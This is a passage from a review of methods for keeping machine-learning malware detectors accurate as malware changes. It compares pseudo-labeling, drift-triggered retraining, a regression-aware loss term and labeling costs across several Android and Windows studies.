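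Pseudo-labels alone did not help in this study. On EMBER, they lowered F1 from 66.3 to between 54.6 and 60.9, even with separate thresholds for the two classes. Minnei and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels are useful mainly alongside a small number of true labels, when analysts can label less than 2% of the files.

Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict the ADAPT results. Minnei and colleagues pseudo-labeled a fixed share of files each time and kept them in the training set, without ADAPT's altered copies or mixup. The choice of model matters too, since ADAPT did not improve a random forest on EMBER either (86.3 before and 86.2 after). The fixed FPR is another difference. Some of ADAPT's gain on the older Android apps came with more false alarms, so the gain would be smaller at equal FPR.

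### Retraining only when the data change

A company can also save effort by retraining less often. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used 23,190 Android malware samples from five families. Their models classified malware by family rather than separating it from harmless apps.

In one study, each family's samples were sorted by date and divided into batches of 50. The study's best drift detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns the region that contains most of a batch. If the ratio of samples outside that region to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the classifier is due for retraining. This check works on unlabeled samples, so new labels are needed only when the classifier is retrained.

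| Updating of a neural network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% |
| When the detector signals drift | 94.9% |
| At every batch | 96.7% |

Retraining only when a drift detector signaled drift recovered 87% of the loss with about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining at every batch. There is no comparison with retraining at every third batch, which would take about as much work and need no drift detector. Two other drift detectors led to accuracies of 94.8% and 93.8%, so the exact timing of retraining may not matter much.

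These accuracies are also optimistic. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples and describe the results as an upper bound. They retrained each classifier on the first 30 samples of a batch and included the other 20 in its test set, which assumes labels arrive almost immediately.

### A loss term that protects old detections

Loss design is also useful during updating, because an updated detector can miss malware that the previous version caught. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues call this security regression in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They found that detectors missed up to 3–6% of previously detected malware after an update. This can happen even when overall accuracy improves.

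The problem is worst when the detector trains only on new files. Companies have a reason to do this, since the testing institute AV-TEST registers about 450,000 new malware samples a day, and retraining on everything becomes impractical. To limit the damage, Ghiani and colleagues add a term to the loss on each training file:

κ · [a + b · (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] · ½‖z_new − z_old‖².

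Here z_new and z_old are the outputs of the new and old models, and κ sets the strength of the term. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the penalty for a given change in output is 1.5 times as large on files that the old model classified correctly as on files it misclassified. The term has the same squared form as spectral decoupling, but it pulls each output towards its previous value instead of towards zero.

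The drawback is that it also holds back corrections, because a is not zero. Suppose that a detector has one logit and the old model gave a malicious file a logit of −2. On that file alone, cross-entropy plus the new term is lowest where

σ(−z) = κ(z + 2).

With κ = 0.1, the logit rises to 0.9 and the detector catches the file, but with κ = 1 the logit rises only to −1.2 and the detector still misses it.

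The experiments show both effects. The table compares training on each new three-month period with and without the term. "Past" means test apps from periods up to the latest update, and "future" means the current period and all later ones. TESSERACT here is a collection of Android apps from 2014–2018.

| Test apps | Detections lost per update, plain | Detections lost per update, with term | F1, plain | F1, with term |
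|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA, past | 3.17% | 1.05% | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| ELSA, future | 3.08% | 0.84% | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| TESSERACT, past | 2.92% | 1.75% | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| TESSERACT, future | 2.09% | 0.76% | 75.1 | 70.7 |

The term reduced the share of malware caught among future TESSERACT apps from 70.8% to 61.9%, because it kept the new detector close to the old one when the detector needed to change. Training on all past files as well as the new ones lost 1.16% of detections on past ELSA apps and 0.54% on past TESSERACT apps, with a higher F1 score in both cases. The term is therefore mainly useful when a company can't store its old data or afford to train on it again.

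### Labels, delay and computing

Labeling is the most laborious part of updating a detector. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, while nearly 300,000 new Android malware samples appear every month. One analyst would need about 3,750 working days to review a month's samples, or about 38 to review 1% of them. The 50 labels a month that helped so much in the ADAPT experiments would take less than a day.

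Labeling delay is harder to avoid, because antivirus vendors can take weeks to agree on a new variant and analysis systems have queues. Most of the updating results above assume that labels for one period arrive before the next begins, so they don't show how a detector performs during the weeks when it faces new malware without labels. Alam and colleagues present pseudo-labels partly as a substitute until real labels arrive.

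Computing time matters less, at least for detectors of this size. ADAPT typically made training take three to five times as long. In the worst case, XGBoost on the newer Android apps, training time rose from 90 seconds to 23 minutes. Classifying a file takes no longer than before. A logit penalty or a pair of class weights adds almost no time to training or classification.

Better features may reduce the need for updates. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) ran files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had a language model write detection rules based on what the malware did. It combined these rules with boosted trees and the language model's own verdicts. After training on files up to September 2019, it averaged an F1 score of 0.982 on BODMAS files from the following year without retraining. The trees alone scored 0.966, or 0.978 with monthly updates. However, running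 every file in a sandbox takes time. The language model also dates from long after 2020, so it may have used information about the test malware from its training data.

### When a fixed loss could still help

A loss function chosen in advance matters most before new labels arrive, or when nobody can update the detector at all. With regular updates, the wait for labels lasts weeks or months, which is too short for a method that can take years to help, such as capped weights. A heavier penalty on false negatives could help immediately, but so could a lower threshold, which an operator can also adjust between updates.

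No published study appears to have tested updating combined with either spectral decoupling or a heavier penalty on false negatives. Yao and colleagues updated their models at each time step in one set of tests, but they used other training methods.

In CITADEL, Haque and colleagues add two terms to cross-entropy. One trains the detector to give an unlabelled app the same label after random changes to about 5% of its features. The other moves the representations of apps in the same class closer together and those of different classes further apart. They retrain the detector every month with labels for newly chosen apps, and report F1 scores 1.1 points above earlier methods on Android apps from 2012–2018 and 13.2 points above them on apps from 2013–2025. Since CITADEL also changes how analysts choose files to label, these gains don't show how much the loss contributed.

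Combining spectral decoupling with pseudo-labels would also require new confidence thresholds. With λ = 0.1, the logit that minimizes the loss for a harmless file gives a probability of 0.84 that the file is harmless, so ADAPT's threshold of 0.97 would exclude it. With the combined loss from the Windows test, the probability of the correct label is 0.76 for a harmless file and 0.91 for a malicious one. If the thresholds were 0.97 for harmless files and 0.70 for malicious ones, typical malware would enter the training set but typical harmless files would not, and the detector could learn to flag more and more harmless files.

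A direct test could start with the 50 labels a month that Alam and colleagues used. A researcher would train one detector with plain cross-entropy and one with the new loss, update both every month with labels that arrive a few weeks late, and keep a copy of each that is never updated. Comparing all four at the same FPR would show whether the new loss still helps once updates begin.
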